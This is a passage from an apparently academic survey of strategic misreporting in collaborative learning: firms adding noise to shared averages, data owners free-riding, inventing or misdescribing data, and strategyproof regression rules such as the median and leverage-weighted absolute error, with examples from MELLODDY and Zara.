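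Repeated dealings can deter lies that the other firms can detect. Suppose again that $\lambda = 2$ and that a firm adds noise of variance 400 while its rivals trust the average fully. It gains 4.0 in that round. If the others then expel it and carry on without it, it loses about 1.8 in every later round, so after three such rounds it has lost more than it gained. The threat of expulsion is much weaker against a firm that only leaves out data, since the others may never find out.

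The game also restricts how firms can lie. A firm's bias must be uncorrelated with the sampling error in its own data, so it cannot multiply its sample mean by some factor, or ignore its data and send an arbitrary number. Allowing these lies could not make honesty an equilibrium, because firms could still add noise. Allowing better defenses might help more, since a firm here can only mix two averages in a fixed proportion. A server that took the median could limit the damage from one extreme report, although in an experiment by Dorner and colleagues firms could still do as much harm by adding more noise. The main remedies Dorner and colleagues propose are penalties for reports that differ from the rest.

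### Whether competitors share data at all

A firm that doesn't want to help its rivals can also refuse to join. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, ask when two firms would agree to pool all their data. Their running example is a city with a few taxi companies, each of which uses trip data to schedule its drivers. More data lowers a company's costs, with diminishing returns. If the companies compete by choosing how much service to offer, company $i$ gains from pooling when

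$$(2-\gamma)\,(c_i - c_{\text{pool}}) > \gamma\,(c_j - c_i).$$

Here $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the two companies' costs when each uses only its own data, and $c_{\text{pool}}$ is the cost they would both have after pooling. $\gamma$ measures how similar their services are, with 1 meaning identical. The left side is what a company saves by pooling, and the right side is the cost advantage it gives up. The smaller company has no cost advantage to lose, so whether they pool depends on the larger one.

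The larger company agrees only if its rival brings enough data. When the part of the cost that data can reduce is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the rival must hold at least 39% of the combined data if $\gamma$ is 0.8, but only 24% if the services are quite different, with $\gamma$ at 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the threshold rises from 39% to 43% if the companies compete on price, a harsher form of competition, and falls to 37% if the learning task is harder, so that costs fall only with the square root of the amount of data.

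The companies could also bargain over how much data to share. Tsoy and Konstantinov find that the smaller company then shares all its data, while the larger one may share very little. If the larger company has four times as much data and $\gamma$ is 0.8, their formula implies that it shares about 2% of its data.

Their market also suggests a value for $\lambda$. A firm's output depends on $-2c_i + \gamma c_j$, so its own costs count $2/\gamma$ times as much as its rival's. To the extent that costs follow squared errors, this makes $\lambda$ at least 2. Firms in such a market would be better off as a group if they pooled their data honestly, but each would still gain by adding noise. The model leaves out that incentive because it assumes that the firms know how much data their rivals have and that the shared data are genuine.

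Results differ in other market models. *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan, 2024) studies two firms that sell predictions and finds that both firms' revenues fall to zero if they share their models fully with each other. If only the firm with the worse model shares, both earn more. The paper also proposes a scheme in which both firms share and neither loses revenue at any point.

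*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) comes closest to treating dishonesty and the decision to share together. In its model, firms compete on prediction quality, and a firm's profit is its market share times the probability that a visitor accepts its offer. Under the recommended contract, the firm with the most data receives everyone else's, and the other firms receive just enough to keep the ratios between the firms' precision unchanged. Suppose two firms make successful offers 40% and 30% of the time, and all the data together would allow 50%. The larger firm then reaches 50%, and the smaller one gets enough data to reach 37.5%. Neither takes customers from the other, and if there are no other firms in the market, both profits rise by a quarter.

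A firm might declare less data than it has, since it keeps its full dataset and its rivals would get less. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that this is never profitable under their contract if additional data have diminishing returns. They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, where the returns did not always diminish. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, and no firm could gain more than 0.04% by under-reporting alone, or more than 1.4% if two firms did it at once.

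This makes the contract strategyproof against lies about the amount of data. Firms send raw data to a trusted pool, so they cannot claim records they don't supply, but the proof does not cover a firm that supplies false records. Federated learning has no such pool, and the server can't even count the records.

### Drug companies that train together

The best-documented case of competitors training a model together is MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with ten pharmaceutical companies, including Novartis, Bayer and AstraZeneca. They trained a network to predict how small molecules behave in laboratory tests, using data on about 20 million compounds that they regarded as trade secrets. All ten companies shared the first layers of the network, and each kept its own private last layers, which made the predictions for its own tests.

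Its designers considered only "honest-but-curious" companies, which follow the protocol but try to learn their partners' secrets (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). The designers argued that manipulating the training data can hurt the manipulator's accuracy more than the others', so "there is no real incentive for active attacks" as long as the attacker also needs a good model.

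*Together or Alone* (Pejó, Tang and Biczók, 2019) has been cited as evidence that competitors have no reason to lie. In the 2018 version of its game (Pejó, Biczók and Tang), two data owners care about the model's accuracy and their own loss of privacy. Neither gains anything when the other is wrong, so the game does not support that claim about competitors. The argument about accuracy is stronger, but it depends on how much of its own manipulation a company can undo, and in Dorner and colleagues' game it can undo all of it.

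An outside firm audited MELLODDY's platform, and at least three of the companies had to review every later change to the code. But each company prepared its own data on its own premises and chose which tests to include, so it could have held back its best data without touching the audited code. Its partners would have had trouble noticing. As Pejó, Remeli and Ács explain in *Privacy @ MELLODDY*, secure aggregation hid each company's gradients, because the main concern was that a rival might find out which compounds a company was working on.

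All ten companies ended up with better models, which is good evidence that nobody added large amounts of noise. The typical improvement closed 4% of the gap to a perfect model for classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% for estimating the strength of their effects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review, calls the gains modest. This could be because companies held data back or because their tests had little in common, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

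The companies may also have benefited little from one another's errors. The gains from collaboration were larger for tests of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug, where a rival's bad prediction probably does little to help a company. The industry calls such work precompetitive, and companies have sometimes shared the underlying data too. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* reports that companies in the eTRANSAFE project shared information from over 10,000 drug safety studies.

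Newer projects pay more attention to who takes part. Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) reports that Lilly interviews applicants about the rigor of their science and has accepted only about 50 of more than 600. Amsen also spoke to Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, who complained about MELLODDY's fairness, not its participants' honesty: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out."

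## Data owners who bear different costs

Agents who want the same model and gain nothing from one another's mistakes can still disagree about who should pay for it. Suppose three data owners want to estimate the same mean from data with a variance of 100. A data point costs them 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 respectively. These costs are an illustration from *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Each owner's penalty is the squared error of its estimate plus what it spends on data.

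| Arrangement | Points collected | Owner 1's penalty | Owner 2's penalty | Owner 3's penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63 | 5.14 | 6.33 | 15.10 |
| Lowest sum | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 6.29 |
| Lowest sum that leaves nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 6.65 |
| Each collects what it likes and shares it | 55, 0, 0 | 3.63 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 7.27 |

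The sum is lowest if owner 1 collects all the data, but owner 1 would then rather work alone. The third arrangement avoids this by having owner 2 collect a small share. However, owner 2 can lower its penalty from 1.74 to 1.41 by collecting nothing, and owner 1 has no reason to collect more than the 55 points it would want for itself. The last row is therefore the only equilibrium.

Free-riding raises the sum of the owners' penalties by 9% here, but the increase grows with the number of owners. A hundred owners with identical costs would together collect only as much data as one of them would alone, and their penalties would add up to five times the lowest possible sum.

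Nobody in this equilibrium sends false information. Lying becomes useful once somebody assigns the work, because an owner can then pretend to have done its share or lie to get a smaller one. Some research deals only with contributing too little. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026), clients adjust the size of their datasets after each round until they reach an equilibrium. The server accepts the sizes they report and weights their models accordingly, so a client could gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

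Owners can also lie about how much data they are willing to collect. In one model in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), an owner gains by understating this amount. The other owners then collect more, and the owner later collects more than it announced and trades its data for their larger datasets.

### Misdescribed data

The three owners could all use each other's data equally well. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, consider agents who each want a model that is accurate on their own data, so how useful a sample is to an agent depends on who supplies it. Each agent wants to keep its error below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ with high probability, at the lowest cost to itself.

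In one example, Alice and Bob need to label two kinds of cases, A and B, and the model must be trained on a case of each kind to learn its label. Alice's data are mostly A and Bob's mostly B, and each draws the other kind with probability $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the error tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 1% and they want to be 95% sure of meeting it. One sample from each is enough, since the two samples cover both kinds 96% of the time. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs 149 samples to be 95% sure of seeing a B, about 75 times the total under cooperation. This is also an equilibrium, because Bob needs no more samples and Alice cannot meet the target with fewer.

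Alice and Bob could still settle on the good equilibrium, with one sample each. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the lowest-cost equilibrium costs more than cooperation, by a factor that grows without limit as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The factor grows slowly, on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which only doubles when the tolerance falls from 1% to 0.01%.

A planner could avoid the bad equilibria by telling everyone how many samples to supply, but the planner would have to know what everyone's data look like. Suppose Alice claims that all her data are B cases. The planner concludes that she doesn't need any A cases and can't help Bob find one, so the plan that needs the fewest samples has Bob supply 149 and Alice none. Alice's claim saves her one sample and makes Bob collect 148 more.

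Procaccia and colleagues remove agents' incentive to misdescribe their data by reimbursing them for every sample the planner assigns, because agents then no longer care how many samples they have to supply. The scheme needs funding. It also assumes that the planner can make agents supply real samples, since an agent that could invent them would keep the reimbursement as profit.

### Overstated quality and unravelling

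In *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues (2024) study owners who lie about the quality of their data. The owners all want a model for the same target population, but each can sample only from an imperfect version of it, for instance because its sensors are worn. Owner $j$'s defect $\theta_j$ is the largest difference, over all the models under consideration, between a model's error on the owner's data and its error on the target population. If the owner trains alone on $n$ samples, then with high probability its error exceeds the best possible by at most

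$$\varepsilon(\theta_j, n) = 2\left[\frac{\alpha}{(1+n)^{\gamma}} + \beta + \theta_j\right],$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants that depend on the learning problem. More data shrink the first term but leave the defect untouched. The same formula holds for a coalition if $n$ is its total number of samples and $\theta_j$ is replaced by the members' average defect, weighted by how much each contributes. An owner's penalty is $a$ times its error bound plus $c$ for every sample it draws.

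An aggregator that knew the defects would admit everyone and collect data only from the owners with the best data. It would ask each contributor for as much as possible without making it prefer to leave. In the simplified scheme that Capitaine and colleagues analyze, contributor $j$ supplies

$$n_j = \frac{N}{L} + \frac{2a}{c}\left(\theta_j - \bar\theta\right)$$

samples, where $N$ is the total, $L$ is the number of contributors and $\bar\theta$ is their average defect. Owners with better data supply less, because they would do well alone and so are easier to drive away.

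If the aggregator has to ask owners for their defects, a contributor can therefore reduce its workload by claiming that its data are excellent. Let $\tilde\theta_j$ be the defect it declares. Compared with leaving, it gains

$$2a\left[(\theta_j - \tilde\theta_j) - \text{the contributors' weighted average of } (\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)\right].$$

A contributor thus does better than it would alone only if it exaggerates more than average. An honest owner among liars loses by staying.

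If four owners with defects of 1, 2, 5 and 8 percentage points all contribute and all declare a defect of 1, they supply equal amounts because their claims are the same. Each owner's gain is then $2a$ times the difference between its true defect and the average.

| Defects of those still in | Average defect | Who would do better alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 8 | 4 | The owners with 1 and 2 |
| 5, 8 | 6.5 | The owner with 5 |
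| 8 | 8 | Nobody |

Economists call this process unravelling. The classic example is George Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers cannot judge the quality of each car, so they offer a price based on average quality. Sellers of good cars then leave the market, which lowers the average quality further.

Capitaine and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium without randomization, the coalition is either empty or contains only the owner with the worst data. The proof has four steps:

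1. No contributor may prefer to leave, so each must exaggerate at least as much as the average. This is possible only if they all exaggerate by the same amount.
2. When they do, each can still gain by declaring a slightly smaller defect. In equilibrium they must therefore all declare the smallest defect allowed.
3. Contributors who make the same claim and exaggerate equally have the same true defect. The model assumes that no two owners do, so there can be only one contributor, and the scheme would need more than one if the coalition had other members.
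4. If that contributor were not the owner with the worst data, the worst owner would gain by joining.

The empty coalition is always an equilibrium, since joining it alone is no better than staying out.

The collapse is so complete partly because the scheme makes contributors no better off than they would be alone, so they quit as soon as others exaggerate more than they do. If contributors kept some of the gains from collaboration, owners with slightly better data than average would probably stay.

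### Tests of quality

Payments, such as those under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, could restore honest reporting, but some owners would have to receive money. To avoid this, Capitaine and colleagues have the aggregator test the data instead of asking owners about them, an approach called probabilistic verification. Each owner that joins first sends a small batch of samples, from which the aggregator estimates the defect in that owner's data. The aggregator then uses the estimates to decide how many more samples to request. For each owner's request, it assumes that the owner's data are somewhat better than estimated and everyone else's somewhat worse, so that a measurement error doesn't lead it to ask for too much and drive the owner away.

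For a task with two possible labels, the aggregator can estimate the defect with a few trusted samples from the target population. It flips the labels in the owner's batch and looks for the classifier with the lowest sum of error rates on the flipped batch and the trusted samples. If the owner's data match the target, the two error rates add up to about 1 for every classifier, because flipping the labels turns correct predictions into errors and errors into correct predictions. The estimated defect is 1 minus the lowest sum, so a sum of 0.9 gives a defect of 0.1.

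With high probability, it is then an equilibrium for everyone to join. It also remains an equilibrium for no one to join, so owners might still need a reason to expect that others will join.

The proof also assumes that the test batch consists of random draws from the owner's data. An owner that picked its best samples would look better than it is. In the practical version, the owners can also see the trusted samples, so a dishonest owner could send copies of them and appear flawless.

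A test after delivery is harder to fool in this way, because it covers the data the buyer receives. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers at an auction gain by overstating how informative their data are, and the buyer cancels the contract if the delivered data fall short. The test has to be lenient because the sample variance exceeds the true variance about half the time, so simply comparing it with the promised variance would reject about half of all honest sellers.

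### Invented data and comparison with others

Suppose an organizer assigns 71 data points to owner 1 and 7 to owner 2, as in the third row of the first table, and checks only how many points each sends. Owner 2 can invent seven numbers. When the organizer returns the mean of all 78 points, owner 2 subtracts its invented numbers and recovers the mean of owner 1's 71 real points. Its penalty falls from 1.74 to 1.41, the same as if it had openly contributed nothing. Owner 3 cannot subtract the invented numbers, so if they average 20 above the true mean, its expected squared error rises from 1.28 to 4.39.

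The competing firms that Dorner and colleagues describe use the same subtraction, but owner 2 only wants to save the cost of seven data points, not to harm owner 3.

Clinton and colleagues prevent this without payments, by comparing each owner's data with the other owners' and giving worse information to owners whose data don't match. They build on *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023), which assumes all owners have the same costs.

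An example with equal costs shows how the comparison works. Let 40 owners each be responsible for 25 points, again with a variance of 100. For each owner, the organizer

1. draws 25 of the other owners' points at random as a comparison set;
2. computes the difference between the mean of the owner's submission and the mean of the comparison set;
3. adds random noise to each of the other 950 points, with variance $\eta^2 = \alpha^2 \times (\text{difference})^2$;
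4. returns a weighted average of all the points, in which noisier points count for less.

The organizer chooses $\alpha$ so that each owner does best by collecting exactly the amount it was assigned. Clinton and colleagues prove that $\alpha^2$ is then at least the number of points assigned, which is 25 here.

With $\alpha^2 = 25$, an honest owner's squared difference averages 8 from sampling error alone, so the noise variance averages 200. If an owner collects one real point and sends 25 copies of it, the squared difference averages 104 and the noise variance averages 2,600. If the owner invents numbers that are off by 20, the noise variance is about 10,000, and the 950 points give the owner about as much information as nine clean points would.

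This also hurts honest owners, because sampling error makes them look slightly suspicious. If a data point costs 0.004, an honest owner's penalty is about 0.35, compared with 0.20 if all 40 owners could trust each other and 1.26 if the owner worked alone.

The full problem has several means, and an owner may be able to sample cheaply for one but not for another. For example, two hospitals might want to estimate the same two means, one for each of two diseases. Each hospital pays 0.01 per data point for the disease common in its area and 1 for the other. If the variance is again 100, each hospital has a penalty of 22 alone and 2.83 under the best division of work. But that division makes each hospital the only source of data on one disease, so there is nothing to compare its data with. The mechanism therefore has each hospital collect only as much data on its common disease as it would want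 for itself, which raises each hospital's penalty to 3.00.

That loss is small with two hospitals, but it can be large when many owners depend on one source. Clinton and colleagues prove that honest collection and reporting is an equilibrium and leaves no owner worse off than it would be alone. With $m$ owners, the sum of penalties is at most $\sqrt{m}$ times the lowest sum achievable without making any owner worse off than alone. The factor is at most 8 if, for each mean taken separately, every owner would do at least as well under the assigned division as it would alone. They also show that, in the worst case, no mechanism can do fundamentally better than $\sqrt{m}$.

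The mechanism is incentive compatible but not strategyproof. Clinton and colleagues prove that a strategyproof mechanism would be of little use here, because each owner's penalty would be at least half of what it would be if the owner worked alone, however many owners took part.

The comparison also depends on all owners sampling from the same distributions. An honest hospital with unusual patients would get the same noisy data as a liar. (Dorner and colleagues' competing firms, whose data may differ, can face a similar penalty, in the form of noise in the information they get back.)

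Where buyers pay for the data, very little comparison data may be enough to discourage false reports. In *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025), the cheapest contributor collects all the data except one point, which the second-cheapest collects as a check. A single point is very noisy, but on average a contributor still earns less by reporting a false mean than a true one. The check costs only the difference between the two contributors' prices for one point, and Chen and colleagues prove that no mechanism can avoid that loss.

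### Beyond normal distributions

These mechanisms compare means, which works for normally distributed data but can reward owners for inventing data when the distribution is different. Suppose the data are tosses of a coin that is more likely to be nearly fair than heavily biased. An owner has tossed it twice and got two heads, so the owner's mean is 1. The best estimate of the coin's chance of heads is ⅔ under the prior that Clinton, Zeng and colleagues use in a simulation in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025). If the owner adds one invented head and one invented tail, the owner's mean falls to ¾, which is probably closer to the others' mean. In the simulation, invented tosses improved an owner's score under every standard comparison the researchers tried.

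Their own rule removes this advantage. The organizer picks one of the other owners' data points at random and calculates the share of those owners' remaining points that are no larger. It then uses the owner's submission to make the best possible prediction of that share, and the owner's loss is the squared error. The organizer already makes the best possible prediction from the real data, so changing the data can only increase the owner's expected loss.

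Such a prediction requires a prior, which is hard to specify for text or images. Clinton and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version without one, in which lying can reduce an owner's expected loss only slightly, by at most 0.0005 with 1,000 points on each side of the comparison. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an honest owner's expected loss is already at most 0.0005 and losses can't be negative.

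The experiments are better evidence for the simpler version. An owner with 500 real questions about encyclopedia articles had an average loss of 0.0003 when it sent only those, and 0.0011 when it added 500 more written by a small language model. Fake pictures of flowers also raised the loss. But the standard comparisons also detected these fakes, and a better generator might make them harder to detect.

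*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) treats generated data as truthful if they capture real knowledge and make the dataset more valuable.

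## Store managers and other reporters whose labels feed a regression

The Spanish fashion chain Zara used to stock its shops based on its managers' requests. Every week each manager received a list of the items in the central warehouse, without the quantities, and replied with how many they wanted of each item in each size. Warehouse staff then cut the requests to fit the stock. Zara rewarded managers mainly for their own store's sales. *Inventory Management of a Fast-Fashion Retail Network* (Caro and Gallien, 2007) suggests that managers therefore often asked for more than they needed, particularly when they suspected that a popular item would run short.

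Caro and Gallien helped Zara replace this system with one that forecasts each store's demand from past sales and the manager's requests, then computes the shipments. *Zara Uses Operations Research to Reengineer Its Global Distribution Process* (Caro, Gallien and colleagues, 2010) estimates that the change raised sales by 3 to 4%. The old system had other problems besides inflated requests, so this figure doesn't show how much those requests had reduced sales. Managers still have a reason to inflate their requests, because the forecast still uses them.

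*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) examines which ways of fitting a regression give the people who supply the data no reason to lie. Zara was one of the examples that motivated the paper.

### Public features and private labels

A regression predicts a number, called the label, from known facts, called features. In the standard model, each agent $i$ has public features $x_i$, such as a store's floor area, and one private label $y_i$, such as the demand its manager expects. The agent can lie about the label but not about the features. The rule fits coefficients $\beta$ to all the reports. Agent $i$ wants its own prediction, $x_i^\top\beta$, to be as close as possible to $y_i$ and does not care about anyone else's.

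Zara's managers fit this model only partly, because they wanted stock rather than an accurate forecast. A manager who expects to sell 40 coats may most want a forecast of 60. Under a strategyproof rule, the manager would then report 60, because such a rule leads agents to report the prediction they want, even if they believe a different one. Companies that process computing jobs, which Dekel and colleagues also mention, fit better. Such a company wants the prediction to equal its true capacity, because more jobs bring more revenue but an overload is costly.

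### Choosing a single number

If all agents have the same features, they all get the same prediction, and least squares sets it to the mean of their reports. A, B and C wanted 0, 2 and 10, so the mean was 4, but C could raise it to 10 by reporting 28. The lie worked because a report's pull on a least-squares fit is proportional to its distance from the fit, so an agent can pull harder by moving its report further away.

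If the rule minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead, every report pulls equally hard, however far away it is. The result is the median, which is 2. C cannot raise it by exaggerating, because a report of 28 would pull no harder than a report of 10. A and B have no reason to lie either, as with the classroom thermostat. The drawback is a total squared error of 68, compared with 56 for the mean.

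Losses that grow faster or slower than absolute error can reward lying. Dekel and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex and grows faster than any linear function, some agent will sometimes gain by lying, unless the model can fit every possible set of labels exactly. A loss that grows more slowly than absolute error can instead reward an agent for understating what it wants. Suppose four agents want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the rule minimizes the sum of the square roots of the errors. It returns 2. If the agent who wants 6 claims to want 4, the rule returns 4, which is closer to 6.

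The economist Hervé Moulin had described all the strategyproof rules for choosing one number in 1980. With one agent, or with everyone else's reports held fixed, the outcome must be

$$\mathrm{med}(y_i, \ell, h),$$

where $\ell$ and $h$ do not depend on the agent's own report. The agent gets its wish if this lies between the two bounds, and otherwise gets the nearer bound. The outcomes it can reach cannot have a gap between them. An agent whose wish fell in the gap might prefer either edge, and a rule that sees only the wish cannot know which.

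For $n$ agents whom the rule treats alike, this leads to

$$\mathrm{med}(y_1,\dots,y_n,\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n+1}).$$

The fixed numbers $\alpha_j$ are called phantoms because they act like the votes of agents who do not exist. They may be infinite. If half of them are $-\infty$ and half are $+\infty$, they cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median (for an odd number of agents). If they all equal 7, the outcome is always 7.

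Phantoms can make the outcome more or less accurate. Evenly spaced phantoms at 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10 reproduce the equilibrium of the mean when reports must lie between 0 and 10. For A, B and C, they give a lower squared error than the median (57.3 compared with 68). But the median has a better worst case, since its squared error is never more than twice the lowest possible. With nine agents who want 10 and one who wants 9, evenly spaced phantoms give ten times the lowest possible error, as the manipulated mean did. The median's error is only 11% above the lowest possible.

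### From one number to a regression

Dekel and colleagues proved that minimizing absolute error remains strategyproof in a regression where each agent supplies one label, if the set of allowed models is convex and the rule breaks ties in a fixed way. It is even group strategyproof, meaning that no group can coordinate lies that help at least one member and hurt none.

Their proof assumes that some agents lie, that none of them ends up worse off, and that the fit changes from $f$ to $g$. We can assume each liar reports exactly its prediction from $g$, since this does not change the outcome. If the model moves a tiny step from $f$ toward $g$, each liar's prediction moves toward both its true and false labels, and the absolute error shrinks by the same amount for both. The step therefore changes the total error equally on the true and the false data. It cannot reduce the error on the true data,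 because $f$ was the best fit there, so it cannot reduce the error on the false data either. Because the problem is convex, $f$ must also be a best fit to the false data. The tie-break then selects the same model both times, which contradicts the assumption that the fit changed.

Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) showed in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that the argument still holds if some agents' errors count more than others', as long as the weights depend only on public features. It also holds with a convex penalty on the coefficients, which statisticians often add to keep a model from fitting noise.

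Chen and colleagues also studied resistant lines, another family of rules. John Tukey's version sorts the points by their feature, divides them into thirds, and draws the line that makes the median residual (label minus prediction) zero in both the left and right thirds. To see why lying fails, suppose that some agents' lies change the line. Two different lines cross at most once, so in at least one of the outer thirds the new line is entirely above or entirely below the old one. If it is above, the median residual there can still be zero only if someone whose true label was on or below the old line has reported a higher one. That agent's prediction has moved up, away from its true label.

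Other rules are strategyproof for choosing one number but not for regression. The 40th percentile is an example, since Chen and colleagues found a case in which an agent gains by lying under its regression version. They also found errors in a 2004 result by Perote and Perote-Peña, who had claimed that a wider family of median-based lines was strategyproof.

### Managers who always want more

None of these rules would stop a manager who wants as much stock as possible from misreporting. Under the median, such a manager gains by reporting a very high number whenever the true number is below the median. The only strategyproof rules for such agents are those in which an agent's report doesn't affect its own prediction.

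Such rules exist. Chen and colleagues show that, for a line with one feature and no two agents at the same point, they all predict

$$c + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j(y_j)\,(x_i - x_j)$$

for agent $i$, where the constant $c$ and the functions $g_j$ do not depend on the reports. Each report tilts the line around the reporter's own point, so it changes everyone's prediction except the reporter's.

These rules are poor substitutes for ordinary regression. If the labels scatter randomly around a true line, none of them can recover that line without bias. Two managers could also agree to raise each other's forecasts, and Chen and colleagues prove that only a rule that ignores all reports is safe from such deals.

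### The price in accuracy

Until recently, no one knew how much accuracy a regression must lose to be strategyproof. Chen and colleagues measured the loss as the ratio of a rule's squared error to that of least squares with honest labels. They proved that for any strategyproof rule this ratio is at least 2 in some cases, but their best upper bound, for the rule that minimizes absolute error, was $n$, the number of agents. With a thousand agents, the best ratio a strategyproof rule could guarantee might have been anything from 2 to 1,000.

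Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) settled the question in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*. The tight efficiency bound is $d+1$ regardless of the number of agents, where $d$ is the number of coefficients, including any intercept.

Their rule weights each agent by its leverage $\tau_i$, which is the amount by which agent $i$'s own least-squares prediction rises when its report rises by one. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $d$. When three agents choose one number, each has a leverage of ⅓, which is why C had to add 18 to its report to raise the mean by 6. The rule chooses the coefficients that minimize

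$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\lvert y_i - x_i^\top\beta\rvert.$$

To see why the weights matter, suppose a chain predicts the change in each store's demand as a fixed amount per unit of floor area. The managers of ten small stores, each with an area of 1, expect no change, and the manager of one large store with an area of 9 expects an increase of 90.

| Rule | Prediction for each small store | Prediction for the large store | Total squared error |
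|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 8.9 | 80.1 | 890 |
| Absolute error, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 8,100 |
| Absolute error, leverage weights | 10 | 90 | 1,000 |

With equal weights, the regression follows the ten small stores rather than the large one, even though fitting the large store would add little to each small store's error. The leverages are 0.89 for the large store and 0.011 for each small one. The rule weights stores by the square root of leverage, which gives the large store nine times the weight of a small one, and it then fits the large store exactly.

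To prove the guarantee, let $r^*$ be the list of residuals under least squares and $r$ the list under the weighted rule. Let $P$ be the projection onto the set of predictions that the model can produce, and write $W(r)$ for the weighted sum of absolute residuals that the rule minimizes. The proof then has four steps:

1. The predictions of the two rules differ by something the model can produce, and $r^*$ is perpendicular to everything the model can produce. By Pythagoras, $\lVert r\rVert^2 = \lVert r^*\rVert^2 + \lVert Pr\rVert^2$, so $\lVert Pr\rVert^2$ is the extra error.
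2. A residual of size one for agent $i$ alone has a projection of length $\sqrt{\tau_i}$. Adding up the agents' residuals gives $\lVert Pr\rVert \le W(r)$.
3. The rule minimizes $W$, so $W(r) \le W(r^*)$.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $W(r^*) \le \sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i}\,\lVert r^*\rVert = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert r^*\rVert$.

The extra error is therefore at most $d$ times the least-squares error, so the total error is at most $d+1$ times the least-squares error. The researchers proposed the weights, and OpenAI's GPT models derived the guarantee.

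For $d=1$, Moulin's theorem shows why no rule that treats the agents alike can do better. Suppose there are two agents. A rule with any finite guarantee must return their common wish when they agree, which leaves only $\mathrm{med}(y_1,y_2,\alpha)$. If they want $\alpha+1$ and $\alpha+3$, the outcome is $\alpha+1$. The squared error is 4, twice the 2 that the mean would give. (An infinite $\alpha$ gives the lower or the higher wish, with the same ratio.)

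For larger $d$, Huang and colleagues use $d+1$ agents and a model whose predictions always add up to zero. If the true labels add up to $t > 0$, the best fit spreads the error evenly and has a squared error of $t^2/(d+1)$. Any agent could lower its report by $t$, and the rule would then have to fit all the reports exactly. Now raise this agent's report back to the truth. For honesty to be optimal all along the way, the agent's squared error at the end must be

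$$2\int_0^t r_i(s)\,ds,$$

where $r_i(s)$ is its residual when all reports add up to $s$. The predictions add up to zero, so the residuals of all the agents add up to $s$. Summing over the agents gives a total squared error of $2\int_0^t s\,ds = t^2$, which is $d+1$ times the optimum. Each agent's path runs through different reports, so the sum is exact only on average over many sets of labels, but this is enough for a worst-case bound.

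The factor of 11 for a model with ten coefficients applies to the least favorable data. In the store example, the factor was 1.12. The guarantee covers only the fit to the agents' own labels, so it does not directly limit the error on new cases.

### What lotteries add

A rule can also choose its outcome partly at random. Choosing among strategyproof rules by lottery does not improve on $d+1$. A more promising idea is to include a manipulable rule in the lottery, along with other outcomes that hurt a liar enough to offset the gain from lying.

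When each agent wants to minimize its expected absolute error, Huang and colleagues select about $d/2$ agents at random, favoring sets whose features differ. The rule fits the selected agents' reports exactly and uses the remaining freedom to fit everyone by least squares. In expectation, the squared error is at most

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1}$$

times the optimum, and they prove that no lottery can guarantee less. If agents instead minimize their expected squared error, lotteries add nothing.

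| | $d=1$ | $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee without a lottery | 2 | 11 |
| With a lottery, agents minimize absolute error | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| With a lottery, agents minimize squared error | 2 | 11 |

For $d=1$, the rule returns the mean half the time and a randomly chosen report otherwise. Suppose C adds a small amount $\delta$ to its report of 10. With probability ½ the rule returns the mean, which is now $\delta/3$ closer to 10. With probability ⅙ it returns C's own report, which is now off by $\delta$. The expected gain and the expected loss are both $\delta/6$, so C has no reason to lie.

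With squared errors, the two effects no longer balance. The mean is 6 away from the value C wants, so moving it slightly closer reduces C's loss a lot, while a small error in C's own report adds almost nothing. C does best by reporting 14.5, which lowers its expected loss from 45.3 to 40.8.

Huang and colleagues show that for every other power of the error, some lottery has a better guarantee than $d+1$. But the designer has to know which power describes the agents, whereas the leverage-weighted rule works for every power. A lottery with a better guarantee can also give a worse result. For A, B and C, the lottery has an expected squared error of 84, compared with 68 for the plain median.

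### Behavior under manipulable rules

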